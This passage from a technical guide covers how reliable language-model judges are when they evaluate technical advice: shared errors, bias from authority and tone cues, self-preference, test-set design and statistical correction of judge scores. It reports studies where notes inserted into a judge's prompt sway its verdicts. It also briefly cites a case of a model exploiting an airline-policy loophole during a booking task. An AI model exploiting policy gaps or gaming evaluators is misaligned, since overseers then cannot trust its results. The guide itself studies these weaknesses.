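A value of 0 means the two models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. In the example above, *e* is 68%, because independent models would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4. With half of the errors shared, the models agree on 80 questions, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

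Newer models still share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received or on a recent court ruling, so missing information explains part of the overlap.

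Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. Their main example was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no reasoning. They compared its 84 most confident errors in rating essays, dialogues and chatbot replies with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same items. These judges gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). The researchers expected about 50%, based on how often each judge gave that rating on comparable items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors, and asking for more reasoning didn't help.

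Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 72 that several people had rated, the raters disagreed on 62. The written criteria may also have left out conventions that the raters followed, which would make every judge err in the same direction. A vague rubric for technical advice could have the same effect.

Models can also learn mistakes directly from each other. A second model in the study, Perplexity's Decider, is built on a Chinese open-weight model, but an OpenAI model labeled some of its training examples. The other judges repeated 87% of Decider's confident errors. Overlapping training text probably matters too, since models trained on the same old tutorials can all recommend a parameter that has since been removed. Models can also share fabrications. All five of Churilov's models invented some of the same package names.

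### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge without a reference answer has to know the solution or work it out. *No Free Labels* examined what happens when it can't, by comparing judges' verdicts with human verdicts on whether models' answers were correct. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the research, the data covered 1,200 answers, and judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. When judges were given reference answers written by people, they agreed much more with the human verdicts and favored their own answers less.

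This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a reference helps a great deal when a question has only one right answer. It matters that people wrote the references, because a reference written by a model may contain the same false belief as the answer. If the models that write the answer, write the reference and judge the answer were all trained on old pandas tutorials, all three may accept `error_bad_lines`. A person can be wrong too, but is less likely to make the same mistake as the models.

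A judge that relies on its own knowledge also distorts comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect. A team that uses last year's judge to test a new model may therefore underestimate the improvement.

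A judge can rate whether an answer addresses the question without a reference answer, but that rating doesn't measure correctness. Manrique and colleagues had language models rate written legal answers for relevance and for correctness against an expert's reference. Qwen 2.5 72B scored highest for relevance, at 0.82 out of 1, but only 0.34 for correctness. GPT-5.4 scored 0.79 for relevance and had the highest correctness score, 0.45. Across the 15 models, those with higher relevance scores tended to have lower correctness scores.

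### Authority, tone and length

Like human readers, judges can be swayed by how an answer is presented. Tests of this effect on code mostly add a cue to an answer without changing what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) gives an example in which a judge correctly rejected a faulty program, then accepted the same program after the researchers added a claim of authority. The study covered C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Superficial changes affected every judge it tested, and larger models were not reliably more resistant.

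In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) measured how individual cues affect judges on CodeJudgeBench, where the judge has to choose between a correct and an incorrect program. They added a short note about the two answers to the judge's prompt. One version called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second the original draft. The note always described the first answer more favourably or as longer, whether or not that answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by two small open-weight judges.

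| What the note said about the first answer | Qwen3-4B, first answer correct | Qwen3-4B, second answer correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first answer correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, second answer correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No note | 68% | 75% | 61% | 44% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 72% | 72% | 78% | 24% |
| Refined revision | 77% | 65% | 87% | 17% |
| Confident tone | 76% | 67% | 93% | 8% |
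| From a well-known model | 70% | 76% | 66% | 39% |
| From the judge's own model family | 67% | 74% | 64% | 46% |
| Long and detailed | 58% | 80% | 30% | 72% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder chose the first answer 93% of the time when that answer was right and 92% when it was wrong, so its verdicts barely depended on whether the code was correct. Two runs on the same pair agreed 86% of the time with this note, compared with 59% without a note, so a consistency check would have made the judge look better.

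Qwen3-4B was less sensitive to the notes, but it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and the percentages exclude the rest. Paying some attention to a note isn't always a mistake, because a revised program is often better than the draft. The problem is that judges gave the note more weight than the evidence in the code.

Describing an answer's style in a note is different from rewriting the answer in that style. Both judges became less likely to choose an answer when a note described it as long and detailed, but this doesn't show that they would penalise an answer for actually being long.

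Zhao and colleagues also report results for an unnamed GPT model, but those figures are not credible. When the correct answer comes first, the GPT model's overall accuracy in code generation is exactly 12.48 percentage points above Qwen3-4B's, both without a note and with each of the 11 notes. The gap is always exactly 8.50 points for code repair and 19.03 points for choosing between tests. Separate measurements of two models would not differ by the same amount every time. The two Qwen models' results don't show this pattern, but the problem reduces confidence in the whole paper.

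These two studies therefore don't establish how strongly such cues affect the best current judges. They also test judges on code, whereas tone and claims of authority probably matter more in explanations. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering, of which 27 covered generated code and only two covered answers to software questions.

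Citations deserve the same suspicion as other claims of authority. When Manrique and colleagues checked the laws and articles that models cited in legal answers, only about half were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. An invented article number looks as precise as a real one, so a citation should count in an answer's favour only after someone has found the source and confirmed that it supports the claim.

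Code comments can contain similar claims, such as "follows the official security guide". A team can remove the comments before asking a judge whether the code works, so that they can't influence the verdict. It then has to check the comments separately, because they are part of the advice and may be false.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises their style or because it tends to make the same mistakes. The second cause also benefits other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without giving the judges reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

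The more similar a model's mistakes were to the judge's, the higher the judge scored it (an average correlation of 0.84). Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The study was observational, so something else could explain part of the link.

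More recent tests found little favouritism in verdicts on correctness. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus to judge 16,800 answers from ten models, including its own. Compared with two independent judges, Qwen3.6-Plus showed no significant preference for its own answers, and the small difference changed direction depending on the comparison judge. Scoring by fixed rules gave nearly the same overall accuracy, 46.8% against the judge's 47.3%. The answers were definite enough to score by rules, which leaves less room for favouritism than open-ended advice does.

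*FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finance tasks, compared GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges of answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. On one research task, Opus, which is from the same model family as Haiku, scored Haiku's accuracy only 0.04 higher than GPT-5.2 did on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two judges ranked the answers almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.94). On business briefs, their rankings for clarity, recency and relevance were at most weakly correlated (−0.03 to 0.29), so the choice of judge could change which brief ranks as clearest.

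### What another judge, a panel or a blind test can fix

Choosing a judge from another company removes only the small part of the overlap that comes from a shared developer. In the Colombian law test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model from another company may be a better judge because it is more accurate, but having a different developer is little evidence that its errors are independent.

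Panels of several judges have the same limitation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by whether the first implies the second. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

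Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, *n* is only 2.2. Adding more similar judges can't raise *n* above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. In the example with 100 questions, sharing half of the errors gives a correlation of 0.375. This is close to 0.39, so the example's assumption is realistic, at least for this kind of task.

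Judges from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, not much higher than the 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the judges' "errors" were reasonable readings. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli did not test code review, where the judges' errors may overlap to a different degree. But three small judges all accepted some of the same wrong contest programs, which suggests that judges of code share errors too.

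The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. In the law test, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote doesn't identify which one. Rao and Callison-Burch also found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best member.

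A panel can still be useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged about 67.5% individually, so the panel did better than a typical member, and the vote in the law test beat 11 of the 15 models. Disagreement also helps identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. The panel was wrong on 37% of the pairs that divided it and 9% of those where all nine agreed. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. A team can therefore send divided cases to a person first, but it shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as proof.

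Judges can also favour an answer because of its position, which swapping the order of the two answers helps reveal. Without any note, Qwen2.5-Coder was right 61% of the time when the correct program came first and 44% when it came second. Its average was 53%, barely better than guessing, but a test that always put the correct program first would have shown only the 61%. Stronger models from 2025 had this bias too. On a separate set of paired answers, all nine of Kohli's judges tended to favour the first answer, although their prompt included a warning against this.

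Judging each pair of answers in both orders and accepting only verdicts that stay the same removes most of the effect of answer order, but doubles the number of judgments. It doesn't correct for a confident tone, which stays with an answer in either position, or for a false belief that the judge applies in both orders. It also can't be used when the judge sees only one answer.

Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort and stops the judge from favouring an answer because a famous model's name is on it. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the well-known name raised Qwen2.5-Coder's preference for an answer by about 5 points, while the label "your own model family" changed little. But the judge may still recognise a familiar style, and it can accept a mistake it shares with the author even when it doesn't know who the author is.

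## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting its scores

To measure how often its judge is wrong, a team needs answers that people have already checked against documentation and by running the code. Other judges can't replace these human checks because they may make the same mistakes. With a few hundred checked answers, the team can estimate the judge's missed-error and false-alarm rates and use them to correct its scores. The correction can fail badly if the judge is better at spotting one system's errors than another's.

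### Building a test set

The team should draw the answers at random from the systems that the judge will grade in practice. If experts review only the answers that the judge flags, they can measure its precision but won't find the errors it missed.

Two experts then label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. They record what any fault is and mark the answers they can't settle, of which there may be many. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of expert-annotated errors in several fields. In one of its medical parts, two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer, and the researchers set these aside as unreliable. Leaving out disputed cases is reasonable, but it probably makes a test set easier than the judge's everyday work.

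At the 6.1% rate found in documentation patches, experts would have to label about 820 randomly chosen patches to find 50 with fabricated content. To get enough faults with less labeling, the team can seed correct answers with errors. For example, it can take a verified pandas answer that uses `on_bad_lines="skip"` and replace this argument with the invented `skip_bad_lines=True`. The test set should include both the original and the altered answer, and the judge should receive them in separate prompts. The judge gets credit only if it flags the altered answer and passes the original. If it flags both, it has not shown that it can detect the invented name, because the answers are otherwise identical.

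The seeded errors should include wrong defaults and outdated instructions as well as invented names. Judges caught seeded bugs more easily than real ones in the Verilog tests, so the team should report results for seeded and real errors separately. It should also adjust the judge's prompt on one part of the set and measure the error rates on another, keeping twins in the same part. Otherwise, the prompt may work well only on the answers used to write it.

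### How precise the error rates are

Suppose a judge catches 40 of 50 faults. Its missed-error rate is 20%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The table gives 95% intervals calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula for percentages from small samples.

| Faults in the test set | Faults missed | Missed-error rate | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
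| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4–21% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11–33% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 15–26% |

Fifty faults are too few to show that a judge that misses five is better than one that misses ten. Even if both judged the same faults, and the first judge caught everything the second did, they would differ on only five faults. When two equally good judges differ on five faults, one of them catches all five about 6% of the time.

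These intervals assume the faults are independent. Ten answers that recommend the same removed parameter provide little more information than one, so a set with many near-copies gives a less precise result than its size suggests.

### Checking the judge's reasons

Judges sometimes flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason, so a flag should count as a catch only if the stated reason identifies the real fault.

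Recchia and colleagues measured how much this changes the results. One part of their collection has 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with a correct and a flawed step-by-step solution. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors harder to notice. The experts also recorded the first wrong step. The table shows how four models did when they judged one solution at a time.

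| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Flawed solutions flagged for the right reason | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

GPT-4o's recall drops from 75% to 41% under the stricter rule, but the rule is probably too strict here because people can disagree about which step is the first wrong one. Even when o3-mini received both solutions with their labels, it named the same first error as the experts in only 73.8% of cases. A language model also decided whether each explanation matched the experts' description, and it may have made mistakes. The judges date from early 2025 or before, and the newer judges in the Verilog tests usually gave the right reason.

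Checking a judge's reasons is hard without a record of the fault. In another part of the collection, models had to find the mistake in an explanation that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model matched the expert's description 24% of the time, and human programmers matched it 26%. If the test set describes each fault, the grader only has to compare that description with the judge's.

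The part of *FindTheFlaws* closest to technical advice contains 648 Python contest problems. For about half of them, the program contains a subtle bug that GPT-4 inserted. Tests confirmed the bugs, and two programmers checked each program. The researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice, so the set doesn't represent ordinary code. The set is also too easy now, since o3-mini classified 97% of the programs correctly. The other parts cover medicine, law, mathematics, science and the constructed language Lojban. They can help a team practise its procedure, but they don't test whether a judge notices invented packages or outdated settings.

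### How a test set can mislead

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes how one wrong setting produced a convincing but false result. Three judges saw a short text with two answers about it and had to choose the one faithful to the text. A language model wrote both answers for the Turkish texts, while the English examples came from an existing benchmark. One judge, GLM-5.2, scored 96% in English but only 64% in Turkish.

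Several checks seemed to confirm this 32-point gap. It had appeared with 50 examples and persisted with 500. GLM's developers had trained an earlier version mostly on Chinese and English, which could explain the gap. When Ballı then had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%, which seemed to show that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's answers. Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's false answers averaged about two words, compared with about 45 for Gemini's, but treated their shortness as one reason a weaker judge would struggle.

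The real cause became clear from reading 20 of the raw examples, none of which contained a usable false answer. Of all DeepSeek's false answers, 81% began with a cut-off phrase such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. The program had limited DeepSeek's answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), the same limit it applied to the judges' verdicts. Five tokens are enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but not for a sentence. Gemini's answers came from separate code without this limit.

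Ballı raised the limit for written answers to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out introductory phrases. GLM's score on its answers then rose from 61% to 100%. The paper is unclear about what this score measures, because its methods section defines "selection" as consistency between two ways of labelling the same answers. On what the paper calls factual accuracy, the same correction raised GLM's score from 84.5% to 99%, so the fault may have affected accuracy less than the main figures suggest.

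More examples could not have revealed the fault, because all of DeepSeek's false answers were defective. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw examples from each source before calculating anything. If 30% of the examples are defective, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one, but if 5% are defective, reading 20 gives only a 64% chance. Teams should therefore also run automatic checks for unusual lengths and for "false" answers identical to the correct ones. Either check would have detected the fault here.

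A program can check seeded errors more easily if they follow a fixed rule. Ballı used a program to change the first number in Turkish sentences but had it skip the change in 20 of 50 cases. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20. The check only tests whether two texts are identical, so it was expected to find them, but it takes almost no effort to run on every pair of twins. It can't show that the altered text is false, because changing "60 seconds" to "one minute" would pass without creating an error.

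**Misread verdicts.** A program can also misread the judge's reply. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a run in which a small model seemed to answer every question correctly. The judge had marked some answers "INCORRECT", but the program looked for "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT". The researchers noticed the error because they had read incorrect answers themselves, but the results contained none.

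A team needs an explicit rule for handling unreadable replies. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing only this rule moved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on identical outputs. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), 30 of 210 responses had no readable verdicts. The judge's error rate was 4.72% on the other 180, but it would be 18.3% if every missing verdict counted as an error. A team should report how many verdicts it couldn't read, and the result with and without them.

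**Labels from another model.** A test set may contain few human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 items, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. A judge's high agreement with the labels in such a set partly reflects agreement between two models.

### Correcting the fault rate

Once a team knows its judge's error rates, it can use them to estimate how many faults are in answers no person has checked. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes such as asking the judge several times.

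The correction follows from how the flags arise. Let *t* be the true share of faulty answers, *r* the judge's recall and *a* its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share *r* of the faulty answers and a share *a* of the sound ones, so the total share it flags, *f*, is

*f* = *tr* + (1 − *t*)*a*

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives *f* − *a* = *t*(*r* − *a*), and therefore

*t* = (*f* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

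If a judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 12.5% of the answers, the estimated fault rate is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but express the formula in terms of accuracy instead of the fault rate.

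The difference *r* − *a* is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and faulty answers equally often, in which case the formula doesn't work. A small *J* magnifies any error in the measured rates. An error of one percentage point in *f* changes the estimate by 1.3 points if *J* is 0.75 and by almost 3 points if *J* is 0.35.

Ignoring the judge's errors makes its scores look more precise than they are. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, at most of the accuracies they tried. Intervals that also allowed for uncertainty in the judge's error rates contained it about 95% of the time.

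The recall in the formula has to be the judge's recall on real faults. Suppose 15% of answers are faulty, and the judge catches 60% of real faults but 80% of seeded ones, and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. It flags 13.25% of all answers. A team that used the recall on seeded faults would estimate a fault rate of 11% instead of 15%.

### When the correction ranks the worse system higher

The formula can also fail when a team uses one judge to compare two systems. Suppose System A fabricates something in 10% of its answers and System B in 15%. The judge catches 80% of A's fabrications but only 40% of B's, perhaps because B makes many of the same factual errors as the judge.

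| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True share of answers with fabrications | 10% | 15% |
| Judge's recall | 80% | 40% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of answers flagged | 12.5% | 10.25% |
| Corrected with a pooled recall of 60% | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Corrected with each system's own recall | 10% | 15% |

The raw scores make the worse system look better by 2.25 percentage points. The pooled correction divides that gap by a *J* of 0.55, which widens it to about 4 points and leaves the systems in the wrong order. The order is right only when each system's score is corrected with its own recall.

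The team would not have noticed the problem from the judge's overall agreement with the experts, which was high. The judge agreed with them on 93.5% of A's answers and 86.75% of B's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a system's score by up to 10 points. In the worst case, it can therefore rank two systems reliably only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

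The same failure occurs with real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points lower (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen (*J* = 0.38).

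Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval from 64 points lower to 53 points higher, which is too wide to be useful. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data did not clearly show a difference in the judge's *J* values for them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, so finding no clear difference in *J* doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe.

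When two systems are close in quality, a small difference in the judge's recall between them can make an improvement look like a loss. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calculates an example in which a new version's true pass rate is 2 points higher than the old version's. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise the new version's good outputs, the measured change is a loss of 0.25 points.

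### When human labels alone are better

Using a separate recall for each system ranks Systems A and B correctly when the error rates are known exactly, but the result is much less certain when those rates are estimated from a realistic number of labels. Suppose experts label 50 faulty and 200 sound answers from each system, and the judge scores another 2,000 from each. The standard error formula that Lee and colleagues use gives 95% intervals of about 6–14% for A and 5–25% for B, so the team couldn't tell which system is worse.

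If experts instead labelled 250 randomly chosen answers from each system and the team ignored the judge, the intervals would be about 6–14% for A and 11–19% for B. Using the judge's 2,000 verdicts would therefore give a less precise estimate for B than using the same number of human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is the better choice. If half of the answers are faulty and the judge recognises sound and faulty answers equally well, it needs to recognise at least about 85% of each, given unlimited verdicts. Applying their condition to a fault rate of 6.1% raises the requirement to about 95%. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

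If a team does use the correction, it should usually label more sound answers than faulty ones, because most answers are sound and even a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. For System A, the approximate rule proposed by Lee and colleagues means labeling two faulty answers for every seven sound ones. The team can first label about ten of each to roughly estimate the error rates, then choose the rest based on those estimates.

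### Combining human labels with judge scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of many judge verdicts. Unlike the formula above, it doesn't require separate estimates of recall and false alarms. The team takes the share of answers that the judge flags in a large sample, then adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in a small one:

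estimated fault rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

Suppose the judge flags 10.25% of System B's answers. Experts check 200 randomly chosen answers and find 30 faulty ones (15%), while the judge flags 21 of the same 200 (10.5%). The corrected estimate of the fault rate is 10.25% + 15% − 10.5%, or 14.75%, close to the true rate of 15%.

The labelled answers have to be a random sample from the system under test. They can't include seeded errors, which would change the sample's fault rate. Most versions of the method also assume that the team doesn't choose what to label next based on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The earlier correction, called the Rogan–Gladen formula, allows a labelled set with an unusual share of faults, provided the judge's error rates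 stay the same. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the team has a random sample or can trust that the error rates carry over.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight if they are only loosely related to the human labels. With a poor judge, the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human labels, which keeps it from becoming very unstable. But it can still be wrong when the judge is very weak. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside its interval of 6–24 points.

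#### How many labels the method can save

Dorner and colleagues show that the possible saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the human and judge verdicts. If the judge scores an unlimited number of answers, the best weighting makes each human label worth

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without the judge. For System A, *ρ*² is 0.46, so 200 human labels would be worth about 370. For System B, where the judge misses most fabrications, *ρ*² is only 0.17, and 200 labels would be worth about 240.

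Their main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit matters most for new systems, which may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model that wrote the answer, as may happen when the judge has documentation or test results.

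For some tasks, even a strong judge saves few human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences in about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If the two outcomes are equally common, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and would save only about 13% of the human labels. People often disagree about which answer they prefer, so a judge that checks facts against documentation should do better.

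### What to report

Fiedler's checklist starts with whether the scores are raw or corrected and, if corrected, by which method. A report should also give the number of human labels, the systems whose outputs were labelled, and the judge's recall, false-alarm rate and *J* for each system, with intervals. It should state what the intervals cover, because one that reflects only the choice of test questions omits uncertainty about the judge. If *J* is low or differs clearly between systems, the team should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

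*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) has 45 questions about the design and use of a judge. Several cover details another team would need to repeat the test, such as the exact model version, the date of access and the full prompt. Others ask whether the test set included hard cases, which prompts the team tried before choosing one, and whether it changed the grading criteria during the work. *LLJ Cards* also calls for more than average results. For technical advice, this means reporting recall separately for fabrications, inaccuracies and outdated claims, since a judge may catch most invented names but few wrong defaults.

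*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an unbalanced set of example verdicts in the judge's prompt could raise a system's measured accuracy but not lower it. It recommends using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples, and reporting the average and spread over at least four different selections of examples.

When the provider updates the judge model, the team can test the new version on the same labelled answers without asking experts for more labels. But when the team needs to judge a new system, it should label some of that system's answers before relying on the old error rates.

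## Arranging the checks in an evaluation pipeline

A judge that misses 30% of errors can still be useful if simpler checks have already removed most of them. A sensible order is to look up names and versions, run the code, and then ask an informed judge about the remaining claims. People then read the answers the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed.

### The order and what each stage hands on

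Lookups come first because they cost almost nothing and are rarely wrong when the list is complete. They also have to come before execution because installing an invented package can run an attacker's code. The judge comes after execution because it makes more mistakes, and people come last because their time is the most expensive. Anthropic's developer documentation similarly advises choosing the fastest, most reliable and most scalable grading method, and it lists grading by code first.

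The order of the checks mainly affects how much the pipeline costs to run. If each check gives the same result regardless of its position, only the errors that every check misses will get through, in any order.

Each stage should pass on a record of the claim, the evidence and the verdict. For the pandas answer, the lookup would mark "`read_csv` accepts `skip_bad_lines=True`" as refuted and cite the version and the reference page. It would mark the claim about short rows as unresolved and include the page's definition of a bad line. Execution would then add the test script and its output. These records give the judge the evidence it needs, and a person reviewing a flag doesn't have to search again. "Unresolved" has to stay separate from "supported" because judges tend to treat a gap in the record as a sign that nothing is wrong, as they did in the experiment on internet standards.

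A judge should not be able to overrule a failed lookup or test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a production system that follows this rule. The system rewrites the prompts of AI agents that review contracts and code. A program checks each proposed change for forbidden instructions and broken formatting before a language model grades it. The model can reject a change that the program accepted, but it cannot approve one that the program rejected. A revised change starts again at the first check, because the revision may have broken something else. In about fifty rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

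This rule works only if the automatic check is right. One check in the same project required an agent's quotation to overlap with a reference passage by at least half, so it failed correct answers that quoted only the decisive sentence. If a lookup's list may be incomplete, the lookup should mark a missing name as unresolved rather than refuted.

### When a failure should block an answer

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes three ways to combine checks: requiring the weighted total to reach a threshold, requiring every check to pass, or mixing the two. A mixture suits technical advice. An invented package in an install command or a command that deletes the wrong data should block the answer, because good explanations elsewhere don't make up for either. A missing detail or a clumsy explanation should only lower the score.

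The decision also depends on how reliable the check is. If most of a judge's flags are false alarms, the pipeline should hold a flagged answer until a person has read it, not reject it automatically.

Someone should occasionally read the automatic rejections too. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

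### An example with assumed rates

Suppose a team checks 1,000 answers. Sixty contain an invented name, 40 others contain a false claim about behaviour, and 900 are sound. The rates below are illustrative assumptions. Lookups catch 48 of the invented names and execution catches half of the remaining errors, both without false alarms. An informed judge has 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Stage | Faulty answers that reach it | Caught | Left |
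|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookups | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| Execution | 52 | 26 | 26 |
| Informed judge | 26 | 18 | 8 |

The judge also flags 45 sound answers, so people read about 63 in total, and about 8 errors remain. An output-only judge used alone, with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, would miss 40 errors and flag 150 answers for people to read.

If the informed judge came first, the same 8 errors would go undetected, but people would have to read 115 answers. The judge would flag the 45 sound answers and 70 faulty ones, many of which a lookup could have caught.

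The drawback of placing the judge late is that only 18 of its 63 flags are correct, because earlier stages have removed most of the errors. Reviewers who see many false flags may start to dismiss correct ones. If they dismissed one in five of the correct flags, about 4 more errors would get through.

Reviewers read the random sample to find errors that every stage missed. Of the 863 answers still passing after the judge, about 8 are faulty. A sample of 50 has only a 38% chance of including even one, so a clean sample from a single batch proves little. Over 20 such batches, the team would read 1,000 passed answers and find about nine errors, enough to start to see which kinds get through. Mixing the sampled answers with the flagged ones, without labels, helps keep reviewers from assuming the sampled ones are correct.

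#### If the stages miss the same errors

The example assumes that the judge finds 70% of the errors that reach it, but teams often measure recall on all errors. A judge with 70% recall on all 100 faulty answers misses 30 of them. The 26 that got past execution could all be among those 30, in which case the judge would catch none of them. If its recall on these 26 harder cases were 35%, it would miss about 17. A team should therefore measure each stage's recall on the errors that got past the earlier stages.

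Stages are likely to miss the same errors when they rely on the same evidence. If the lookup and the judge both use an old documentation page, an outdated claim can pass both. The model that wrote the answer may have used that page too. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that retrieves current documentation before it writes code and then checks the result automatically. The system reduced library-related errors by 38.1–54.6% across five models. This approach is worth using, but a later lookup in the same documentation will probably find fewer of the remaining errors. Running the code with the user's version of the library provides evidence from a different source.

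### What a judge costs

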